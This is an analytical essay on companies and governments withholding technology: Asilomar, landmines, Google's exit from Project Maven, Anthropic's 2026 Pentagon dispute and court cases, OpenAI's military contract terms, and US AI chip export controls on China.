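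Berg later acknowledged that the organisers had left these subjects out deliberately, saying that there was too little time and that the immediate question was safety. He had a point, because a four-day meeting on every subject would not have reached agreement, and experiments were on hold. But the Soviet programme makes the omission of weapons look worse than it did in 1975, and there is no sign that the organisers expected to take up the missing subjects at a second meeting.

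Outsiders did have a say in some places. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months. A board of residents, none of whom worked in the field, then heard evidence and let the research proceed with some extra safeguards. Congress considered several bills in 1977 but passed none, partly because biologists lobbied hard against them. The scientists who had asked for guidelines in 1974 used their standing to help defeat the bills.

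### Selling, using and drafting

| | Landmines | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|
| What the withholder gave up | Exports, but not use | Two kinds of experiment |
| How long it lasted | 32 years, until the transfers to Ukraine | About seven months |
| Substitutes | Other exporters stopped too, but armies and armed groups could make their own | Few laboratories had the materials and skill |
| Enforcement | National export laws, then a treaty backed mainly by criticism | Loss of research money and reputation |
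| Part in writing the rule | Came late, sought exceptions and left | Wrote the first draft |

A short pause is safer for the person pausing, but the landmine case shows that a refusal can last for decades without a rival supplier appearing. Biologists kept to their pause because a small number of funders and colleagues could punish them. As far as anyone can tell, mine exporters held back because the trade was worth little and had become disreputable. Those were weaker reasons, and the restraint failed when governments near Russia decided that mines might save their countries.

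Taking part in the negotiations matters less than the table might suggest. American diplomats took part at Oslo but lost, because the proposed rule would forbid something their government meant to keep and enough other governments were prepared to go ahead without the United States. The biologists never had to choose between accepting such a ban and leaving the negotiation. They wrote a rule that let them go back to work, which made it easy for them to stay but also left the result open to Wright's criticism.

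Asilomar, which advocates of pacing AI development like to cite, also benefited from lucky timing, because the biologists paused before an industry depended on their experiments. Genentech was founded in April 1976, more than a year after the pause ended.

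## AI companies that refuse military uses

Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026 both lost Pentagon work over how the military might use their AI, and other companies took over the work. Google chose to leave, but Anthropic wanted to keep selling on two conditions and the government expelled it. The replacements were also American companies under the same laws, so the rules at stake were the limits on use set by contracts and company policies.

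### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. The project trained software to find and label vehicles, buildings and people in the footage. Google joined that September as a subcontractor, supplying machine-learning software and engineers to adapt it. Analysts still checked what the software flagged, and Google described the work as "non-offensive". But commanders use drone video to decide whom to strike, and many Google employees didn't accept that description.

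Most Google employees learned of the company's Pentagon contract in March 2018, when the news site Gizmodo reported it. About 4,000 eventually signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel it and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. Google said the contract was worth $9 million, though leaked emails suggested that managers hoped for much more later. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would finish the contract but not renew it in 2019.

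A week later Pichai published Google's AI Principles. Google promised not to build weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. It said it would still work with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

Maven continued, and by the end of 2019 journalists were reporting that Palantir, a data-analysis company with long-standing intelligence customers, had taken over Google's part. Palantir's Maven software now helps officers choose targets, and in 2024 the company won a contract for it worth up to $480 million. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, wrote in the Washington Post in 2019 that elected governments, not technology executives, should make policy.

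A rival replaced Google as the supplier, and it objected on principle to the kind of limits Google's staff wanted. It is less clear that the rival's rules were weaker, because no published contract had restricted the Pentagon to "non-offensive" uses while Google was the supplier. Google gave up a chance to ask for limits, but there is little sign that it had been asking for them.

### What Google's exit changed at the Pentagon

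In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles requiring AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" meant, among other things, that people could switch off a system that misbehaved. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory group of outsiders, had drafted the principles after 15 months of consultation that began within weeks of Google's announcement. Officials wanted to win back engineers who distrusted them, and press coverage at the time linked the effort to the Maven protest.

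The protest probably hastened the principles and may have made them more specific. It wasn't the only cause, because the Pentagon had had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012 and was expanding its AI work anyway. Google also had another route to influence through Eric Schmidt, who chaired the board that drafted the principles. He had run Google and still sat on its parent company's board when the drafting began. None of the five principles would have stopped anything that Maven did, and Google's exit changed only the project's supplier.

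On 4 February 2025, less than seven years after adopting it, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should work with governments to support national security. Google's example had not kept its rivals from loosening their own policies. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to American defence agencies that November.

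In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had gone further into military work than any competitor. In a February 2026 statement, it said that in June 2024 it became the first frontier AI company to put models on the government's classified networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed and sets out the facts that neither side disputes.

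Anthropic had already loosened its terms for the Pentagon. Its military usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means to change or shut down a model once the Pentagon or a contractor had installed it. Officials had accepted these terms when they gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

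In the autumn of 2025, during talks about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on killing without human supervision and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill unsupervised. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may lawfully buy location records or browsing histories from a data broker, and AI could combine millions of them into profiles of people nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

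The Pentagon held that Congress and the president decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not add prohibitions of its own. Officials also worried about having to seek a company's permission during operations. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy, but the idea of such a call understandably alarmed officials, because an officer under attack can't wait for a vendor to answer.

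On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. The order matters for judging what Anthropic lost by refusing, because if the company had accepted the clause, it would have kept the Pentagon as a customer but lost the two limits.

### The ultimatum and the label

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", which would bar it from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were inconsistent because they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use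 and too important to do without.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal label, dated 3 March, was narrower. The company reads it as applying only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts (Amodei 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*).

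In the terms used for the other cases, Anthropic was practising conditional supply rather than withdrawing. It was content to continue under its existing contract, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if they couldn't agree. Unlike Google, which had decided it didn't want the work, Anthropic wanted it but overestimated either its product's value to the Pentagon or the Pentagon's patience.

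Anthropic had little bargaining power because several companies offered models of similar quality and the Pentagon was only modestly locked in to Claude. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move was nearly complete. Replacing Claude therefore took about seven months, a little longer than the president had allowed.

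Unlike the buyers of reactors and drones, the Pentagon could also punish its supplier. A government that wants an American reactor can turn to Russia instead, but it can't threaten Westinghouse's sales to other customers. Anthropic told the court that the full set of penalties could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm. Few companies could afford to risk such losses by threatening to withhold their technology, and other suppliers have probably noticed.

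### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on the day the deadline expired, and published part of the text in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It named three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two are essentially the same as Anthropic's. OpenAI argued that its contract protected them better than Anthropic's had.

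| | Anthropic's military terms | OpenAI's contract, as published |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Permitted uses, with listed prohibitions | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | At first, no "unconstrained" monitoring of private information; from 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
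| Means of checking | None beyond the contract | Models run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own filters and cleared staff |

The replacement contract is weaker on weapons. Anthropic's prohibition applied regardless of what the law allowed, while OpenAI's applies only where some other rule already requires human control. The main such rule, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. A weapon that passed the directive's reviews could select and attack targets by itself, arguably without ever triggering the contract's limit.

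OpenAI replies that its contract locks in today's laws and policies, so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this. The testing requirement cites the 2023 version of the directive by date, but the sentence on human control has no date.

OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, and the contract covers only models in data centres. That limit would keep OpenAI's models from controlling a drone that has lost its radio link. It gives less assurance about a drone with a good connection, or about software in a data centre that draws up a list of targets and passes it on.

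The two companies' terms on surveillance ended up much closer. The first version of OpenAI's contract forbade little that the law didn't already forbid. The amendment of 2 March forbids deliberately tracking Americans through commercially purchased data, which was close to the centre of Amodei's complaint. The word "intentionally" in the amendment may still allow an agency to collect Americans' data while looking for somebody else. OpenAI also announced that the National Security Agency and other Pentagon intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement.

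OpenAI can probably enforce its limits better than Anthropic could, because it can run filters that detect forbidden requests, whereas Anthropic had to trust its customer. OpenAI also keeps "full discretion" over these safeguards. It is odd that the Pentagon accepted this while accusing Anthropic of wanting a veto. Outsiders don't know what would happen if a filter blocked a lawful use that a commander wanted.

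OpenAI, the substitute supplier, weakened one disputed limit, kept most of the other after an amendment, and added ways to check compliance. Anthropic's refusal was not the only cause, since OpenAI had its own reasons to want limits and many of its employees demanded them. But the amendment came three days after the first agreement, amid an outcry that would hardly have happened if Anthropic had signed quietly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had rushed the deal. Contrary to the usual warning, Anthropic's refusal very likely improved its rival's surveillance terms.

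### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had used two laws. The district court in San Francisco suspended the penalties on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most claims on 27 August. The law at issue there defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Judge Rita Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would do so. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. Michael had told Amodei "we are very close here" in an email about a draft contract the day after the formal designation.

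A federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the parallel designation, made under a 2018 law on federal supply chains, and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised.

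The law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the appeals court didn't dispute Judge Lin's reading of the statute she applied, but held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. The courts did interpret some of the same events differently. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Judge Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

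The appeals court and Judge Lin also differ on what provoked the government. In its April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), the appeals court pointed to Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses. Judge Lin thought the refusal alone would not have led to the penalties, since the two sides had negotiated politely for months. If she is right, a company that refuses quietly may lose only the contract. But if Anthropic had refused quietly, there would have been no public outcry and probably no amendment to OpenAI's terms.

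As of early December 2026, the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported the government's opposition on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

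Anthropic's relations with the rest of the government are much warmer, even though a separate Commerce Department order in June took two of its models offline for 18 days. In April the company offered agencies Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using it within weeks. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that approved public-sector security teams can now use Mythos 5.2 in a government cloud run by Amazon. With a product that was hard to replace, Anthropic recovered some of its standing within weeks. Its position was much weaker in February, when it was selling a general-purpose model with close competitors.

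### Staying inside or being able to leave

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made the classic case for staying in military work in October 2018, while Google was leaving it. He argued that a company that withdraws has less opportunity to join the debate about how to use new technology responsibly. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2026. It wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and the AI companies, asked that every company get the same terms, and expected to join a Pentagon working group on emerging capabilities and privacy.

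Some evidence supports the argument that withholding a technology forfeits influence over its standards. OpenAI won its surveillance amendment as a supplier, and engineers who run the filters know things about military use that outsiders never will. But access gave Anthropic little protection. It had been on classified networks for about 20 months, with high clearances and consistent praise, yet its limits lasted only until the Pentagon objected. OpenAI has not yet publicly disagreed with the Pentagon over a use that OpenAI considers forbidden and the Pentagon considers lawful.

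Defenders of refusal point out that a supplier that will never leave can only make suggestions. Amodei's statement that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree was credible because he gave up the contract. In late February, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their employers to insist on the same two limits. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in. They were proposing a supplier cartel, and if every capable American company had joined, the Pentagon might well have accepted the limits.

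The common front ended within hours, when Altman, who had said he shared Anthropic's red lines, signed a contract with softer ones. Such a front would be hard to maintain anyway, because competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on whom to refuse, and xAI had shown no interest in joining. Even so, the employees were right that Anthropic had a good product and a credible threat but lacked other companies willing to make the same threat.

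The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, rejects the idea that suppliers should influence military use at all, from inside or outside (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). It accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor supplying a critical system and keeping control over lawful uses of it. On this view, Google behaved better than Anthropic because it simply left.

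The democratic argument has merit, because voters can't remove Amodei and a less scrupulous executive might use the same power to obstruct a war he disliked. But every government contract has terms, and officials are free to reject them, as Judge Lin emphasised. A company therefore can't impose its terms on them. The argument would be much stronger if one company controlled a technology that the armed forces could not do without.

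Jack Shanahan, a retired general, ran Project Maven when Google refused to continue working on it. In February 2026 he wrote that he sympathised more with Anthropic than he had with Google, and that no current language model belonged in a fully autonomous lethal weapon. His comparison suggests that a narrow condition based on what a supplier's product can't safely do persuades people who are not persuaded by a general objection to war.

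### Outside the contract

Some of the dispute's effects appeared outside the market for Anthropic's products. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Pentagon from using AI for domestic mass surveillance, for lethal force without human authorisation, or to launch nuclear weapons. The bill had little chance in that Congress because Democrats were in the minority. They will control both chambers from January 2027, though the president could still veto a bill.

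OpenAI has moved in the same direction, at least in its public commitments. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes principles published in July, in which the company repeats its three red lines and supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. The principle on autonomous weapons applies even where policy doesn't require human control, so it is stricter than February's contract language. If Congress wrote that principle into law, "all lawful uses" would exclude what Anthropic had tried to exclude by contract, and every supplier would have to comply.

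Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store the day after the president's order, and many people announced they were deleting ChatGPT. Downloads are a poor guide to opinion on autonomous weapons, since some people were reacting to the president and others were curious. But they gave OpenAI a commercial reason to tighten its terms. Former officials, retired officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, and 149 former judges filed court briefs supporting Anthropic.

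None of this has visibly made the Pentagon more cautious. In April, while the dispute was in court, the military revised its doctrine on choosing targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the new text describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The text also states that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. In September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

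### The rules that apply to military AI

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, remains the most important American rule on autonomous weapons. It doesn't ban them, but senior officials must review most weapons that could select and attack targets without further human action, both before development and before use. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent. The weapons must also pass realistic tests. A more basic difficulty, which Tan (2026) points to in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, is that people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

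The directive is a policy, so the department that must follow it can also rewrite it. A presidential memorandum in early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, another version of the Bloomberg report. The difference between the two companies' contracts therefore matters in practice. A looser directive would broaden what "lawful" means for any supplier whose limits refer to current policy, but it would have had no effect on Anthropic's flat prohibition.

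The United States also wrote the main international text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department launched in February 2023. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. They agreed to review new weapons for compliance with international law, train operators, test systems throughout their life cycles, and be able to deactivate any that behave unexpectedly. The declaration is not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia endorsed it. Most signatories had bought no advanced military AI from the United States, so American influence over the text probably came more from alliances and early drafting than from sales.

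The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 50 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the document from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 endorsed the document from the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, signed its declaration at first. The declaration has 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing.

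The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) now lists 45 states, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine. Some of these are among the world's most active makers and users of military drones. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not listed. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, noted that the declaration was the first REAIM document that neither the United States nor China had supported.

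When the United States declined to sign the summit's text and gave up influence over it, American companies were supplying the Pentagon with some of the best models in the world, and none had withheld its technology. The text would not have settled Anthropic's dispute anyway. It leaves governments to decide how much human control a weapon needs, and American law governs the surveillance of Americans at home, where Amodei had found the gap.

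## AI chips withheld from China

Anthropic had little leverage over the Pentagon because other companies sold similar models. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, has no such close competitor in China. Since October 2022 the US government has refused to let it sell China its best chips, and has reversed its policy on the next best several times. Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. When Washington offered to resume some sales, Beijing held them up. Even so, US officials have based much of their chip policy since 2025 on the warning that a rival will write the rules.

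### The argument for exporting

*America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, commits the Trump administration to spreading American AI systems, computing hardware and standards throughout the world. Failing to meet other countries' demand would be an "unforced error" that sent them to America's rivals, according to a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, a White House executive order from the same month, extends the aim to American "governance models".

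The president's advisers were blunter. Sriram Krishnan wrote "Winning the AI race = market share", which AI Frontiers quoted in a critical commentary, *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025). David Sacks warned that China was exporting Huawei chips together with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that the United States would forfeit the race in much of the world unless its own products were as easy to buy. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, compared the situation to 5G, where, in his view, countries bought from Huawei because Washington had no package to offer them.

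Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, applied the argument to China itself when he called the export controls a failure in May 2025. According to Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*, he said that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in about four years, and that the controls had given local companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. Huang had an obvious interest, since he expected the Chinese market to be worth $50 billion in 2026.

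In third countries, the fear is that a Chinese exporter will replace Nvidia. A separate claim about China is that American refusals to sell chips fund Huawei's development by sending it customers it could not otherwise have won. The claim about China looks stronger at first because it matches the case in the earlier worked example where a mediocre rival improves by filling orders the withholder turned away.

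### Two meanings of "standard"

Both claims use the word "standard" loosely. Nvidia does own a standard in the sense of a technical platform, CUDA. Released in 2007, CUDA is software that lets programmers run general calculations on Nvidia's chips, and it includes libraries of ready-made routines for the operations that AI models need most. Code written for CUDA normally runs only on Nvidia's hardware. This locks developers in, because switching to another chip means rewriting and retesting that code, often with worse tools and fewer experienced engineers.

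A safety or security rule might specify how a developer must test a model before release, or whom a data centre may serve and how it must guard against theft. CUDA does not govern any of this, and a programmer can use it to train a model whether or not anyone tests that model carefully.

Dominance in technical standards does not seem to bring influence over safety rules. It is hard to find a safety rule that a country adopted because its programmers used CUDA. AI Frontiers reports that 100 of 103 Chinese AI models from 2024 were trained on American hardware. Yet in 2023, when Nvidia still supplied most of the country's AI chips, China wrote its own rules for generative AI, which require that a model's output reflect "core socialist values". The European Union also depended on Nvidia, but it passed its AI Act in 2024 over the objections of many American companies.

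Selling chips doesn't even ensure that buyers use American models. AI Frontiers argues that a country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment must also use Huawei's software, whereas AI chips are general-purpose and many Western companies already run Chinese open-weight models on American chips. Dean Ball, the main author of the executive order on exports, has acknowledged that the United States might subsidise data centres abroad "only to find" that they were running models from China.

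A better argument for exporting chips is that some rules could be built into them. The Action Plan proposes features that let a seller verify where a chip is, and the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to make such checks. Such rules reach only the countries that buy American chips, so wider sales would extend them, but they also make the chips less attractive. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether one of its chips contained a back door, which Nvidia denied. Buyers of American encryption had more reason for similar suspicions in the 1990s.

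### Four years of reversals

American policy has moved back and forth between refusing, selling and selling on conditions.

| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Requires licences to send China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| October 2023 | Covers more chips and more countries, to stop buyers getting round the first rules |
| January 2025 | Publishes the AI diffusion rule, which extends licensing to most of the world |
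| April 2025 | Blocks the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls |
| May 2025 | Says it will not enforce the diffusion rule |
| July 2025 | Agrees to allow the H20 again, and orders a programme to promote AI exports |
| December 2025 | Announces that approved Chinese buyers may have the H200, about six times as powerful as the H20 |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries, and formally rescinds the diffusion rule |

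Under a January 2026 rule, US officials review each licence application to export the H200 to China individually. The exporter must show that American customers have enough supply, and the chips must undergo independent testing in the United States. The buyer must also have safeguards on who can use the chips, including remotely (Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). The US government takes 25 percent of the sales.

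The American AI Exports Program, which the July 2025 order created, also has formal conditions. The Commerce Department was to invite groups of companies to propose packages of hardware, models, software, applications and standards, each aimed at particular countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *AI Plan Seeks to Boost Exports, Strengthen Export Controls*. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that, under the Action Plan, deals were meant to "meet U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". In December 2025, however, AI Frontiers found that most of the deals announced so far were plain hardware sales, often with no published conditions, so there was little sign of the rules that were supposed to follow from the sales.

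### Chips in exchange for security

The Biden administration's diffusion rule was the most ambitious attempt to use access to American chips to spread security rules abroad. It sorted countries into three groups (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Close allies could buy chips with almost no restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained cut off. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the Gulf states, were in a middle group.

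A company in the middle group could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 Nvidia H100s a year without a licence. The H100 is a chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Each country in the group had a cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to 2027, and its government could double the cap by signing an agreement with Washington. Companies that ran data centres could exceed the cap only if they met strict security standards and reported regularly. American cloud companies had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country.

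This was conditional supply, and it covered more countries than any earlier case in nuclear fuel or drones. Huawei, the buyers' best alternative, had few chips to spare, so Washington could ask for a lot. Nobody knows how much it would have obtained. The baseline security obligations for data centres were due to apply from January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), but the government gave up enforcing the rule eight months earlier.

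In one 2024 deal, G42, an Emirati technology company that wanted American chips and an investment from Microsoft, sold its stakes in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Huawei equipment. The promise of chips thus changed a buyer's conduct before any large delivery. But the Biden administration took months to help arrange the deal and never reached a broader agreement with the Emirati government. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy doubt that officials could negotiate dozens of such deals at once.

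The diffusion rule also annoyed friendly governments that it placed in the middle group, including India's and Israel's. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that if a stricter policy covered close allies, Washington could lose the cooperation of Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment China needs to produce its own chips. This fits Drezner's point that threatening capable allies is dangerous.

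The rule that replaced it in November 2026 is narrower. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips had been renting them in data centres elsewhere, especially in South-East Asia. Now an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) translates this into hardware. One H100 counts for 15,832 units, so the limit is

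12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

or about 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. The exporter must also collect the data centre's checks on its customers and their owners. If the data centre won't provide them, officials presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use unless it can resolve the doubt.

A Malaysian data centre that wants American chips therefore has to screen its customers to American requirements. The rule uses a chokepoint in Farrell and Newman's sense. Its legal basis is less secure than its reach suggests, because the Commerce Department had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States.

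Nvidia has started setting its own conditions. Shortly before the rule appeared, it reportedly told foreign cloud companies that at least 51 percent of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

The United States can use chip exports to spread security rules abroad, and CUDA's popularity helps because it makes American chips hard to replace. But Washington secured those rules by threatening to withhold the chips, which advocates of exporting warn against. The rules also cover only who may use the chips and how to guard them. They don't specify how developers should test models, though Washington could in principle make that a condition too.

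### What Huawei can supply

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's chips are also much weaker than Nvidia's.

| Estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total computing power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Average per chip, in H100-equivalents | 0.6 | 3.9 |

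Huawei's main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Huawei has relied on smuggled memory and on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

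These figures may slightly understate the value of Huawei's chips for some uses. The speed of running a finished model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate, and Huawei's newest chip may offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Huawei also links far more chips into one system to make up for their weakness. But its software, CANN, which dates from 2018, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

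Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim Tech Buzz China examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Chinese companies can therefore do some of the hardest work without Nvidia, though it takes them more time and money. Chinese chipmakers can't yet make enough chips to meet demand.

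Satellite pictures show the same shortage. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its power at 170 megawatts and its computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on its cooling equipment and Huawei's chip supply. That capacity is about 7 percent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest American site, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. China has plenty of electricity, but Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing with the same power. Horinger should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, but Colossus 2 will also have grown by then.

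Sacks's fear about third countries therefore looks premature. AI Frontiers reported that Huawei was not yet exporting AI chips in December 2025 and was unlikely to do so before it had met demand at home. At the output that Epoch AI expects, meeting that demand will take years. A token shipment to a friendly government is possible at any time, but it wouldn't set anyone's standards. Chinese models are spreading abroad, but they run well on American chips, so selling more of those chips won't stop them.

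### Beijing turns the chips away

If American refusals drove Chinese buyers to Huawei, renewed sales should have brought some of them back. By January 2026 Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, nearly three times Nvidia's stock, at about $27,000 each, according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips*. But that month Chinese officials told companies not to buy the chip unless necessary and told customs agents not to let it in. They had blocked the weaker H20 in much the same way the previous August, a few weeks after Washington allowed its sale.

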